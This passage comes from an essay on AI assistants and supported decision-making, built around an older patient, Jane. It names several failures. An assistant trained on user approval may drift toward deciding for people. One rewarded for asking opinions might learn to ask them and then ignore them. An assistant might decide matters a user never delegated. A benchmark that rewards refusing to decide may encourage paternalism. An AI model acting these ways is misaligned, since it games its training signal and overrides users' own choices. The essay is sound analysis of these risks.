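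John's caution affects Jane, but other husbands are reckless, so across a country their influence partly cancels out. A popular assistant has the same leanings in every home. Suppose its wording makes two patients in every hundred refuse a treatment they would otherwise have accepted. Among a million patients, that is 20,000 extra refusals. Each transcript could look fair, and none of the 20,000 could tell that the wording had changed their decision.

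A developer can detect an effect like this only by comparing many conversations. They could randomize whether each patient hears first about a treatment's benefit or its bleeding risk, then see whether the two groups choose differently. Random order would also keep the influence from adding up across patients, since it would push some toward the treatment and others away from it, but it would not make any one patient's choice freer.

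Subías-Beltrán, Pujol and de Lecuona (2025) warn in *Safeguarding Autonomy* of a tunnel vision in which users come to believe that a system's results include every option. One remedy is a second supporter, and Kohn notes that having several lowers the risk of exploitation because it makes a person less isolated. But two apps built on one model may leave out the same flats, so Jane would do better to ask an assistant from another developer, or her daughter.

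One advantage of uniformity is that a developer who discovers a leaning in an AI can correct it for every user at once, which nobody could do with human supporters such as husbands. But a developer could also introduce a leaning just as widely, which is one reason to have outsiders run the tests.

### Approval and dependence

Training an assistant on users' approval may push it towards deciding for them. Users in Anthropic's study were more likely than average to give a thumbs-up to conversations in which the assistant took over their judgments. In the investment study, the assistant that made recommendations took less effort to use, and about half of the participants preferred it. Sturgeon and colleagues see a tension between training models to follow instructions and supporting people's agency.

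Developers could ask for a rating a month later, after people have lived with the decision, but the ratings would then partly reflect luck. They could also directly reward the conduct in the table. An assistant might then learn to ask for Jane's opinion and ignore it, so developers would need to keep the test with reversed wishes out of training and use it only as a check.

People can depend on an assistant so much that their right to dismiss it exists only in name. Jane can delete hers in a moment, but it holds her appointments, her notes and the only record of what she said on Monday. Subías-Beltrán and her co-authors distinguish two ways of relying too much on a system. In forced over-reliance, people must use the system or be shut out of something, as Jane would be if the clinic took bookings only through an app. In passive over-reliance, people rely on the system because they trust it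 too much or are tired of managing things themselves.

Skills can fade as well. Buijsman and colleagues cite a study in which students gave better feedback on one another's work with an AI tool, then did markedly worse when researchers took the tool away. Practice without the tool may solve this for students. But Jane's memory will not improve with practice, and removing her prompts to keep her independent would be cruel. She needs to be able to change helpers. The assistant should keep her records in a form that Eleanor or a rival product can read, and the clinic should keep answering the telephone. Somebody could test this by having another helper take over for a week while the first assistant is still available.

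### Choosing to hand a decision over

A user may reply that she wants the assistant to decide, and that handing over a decision is itself an exercise of autonomy. Subías-Beltrán and colleagues accept much of this. They write that complete control over one's life would take endless time, and that people reasonably give up parts of it to services that act for them. They want to protect people's ability to decide when to give up autonomy and in what form. Buijsman and colleagues add that a programmer who can no longer write code alone may have lost nothing important if she now achieves more with an assistant. They worry more about people losing control over their decisions and values.

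Refusing to decide for someone who asks can itself be paternalistic. Barclay describes an example from the philosopher Seana Shiffrin, in which someone refuses to help a friend build a bookcase because he thinks the friend asks for help too often and ought to learn carpentry. HumanAgencyBench rewards a similar refusal. When its imaginary users ask a model to make a major decision for them, some pleading stress, the model scores well by leaving the decision with them. That is a sensible default when a stranger asks in a single message whether to quit a job, but it is harder to defend when a woman has thought about the matter for a month, knows how the assistant tends to advise and wants it settled.

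Her choice to delegate, however, covers only what she knew she was handing over. If she asks for help with a message and the assistant decides she should leave her boyfriend, it has made a decision she never delegated. She also has to be able to take the decision back, which means finding out what the assistant has done while it can still be undone. Many people never choose to delegate at all. They accept one suggestion, then another, and after a year the assistant is deciding how they spend their mornings. An assistant could ask every few months which decisions they want to go on leaving to it, and ask again if they don't answer.

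A decision the assistant makes for someone is not a supported decision, even if that person made a well-informed choice to delegate it. The woman who tells it to pick a restaurant has decided how to spend her evening, but the assistant picks the restaurant, much as the nephew with a power of attorney picks his aunt's shares. That is no cause for concern with a restaurant. But if Jane says, "You decide about the drug," the assistant can tell her which option it would recommend and why, and then ask her to say yes or no. If she still wants someone else to choose, it should ask whether she would like Eleanor to do it.
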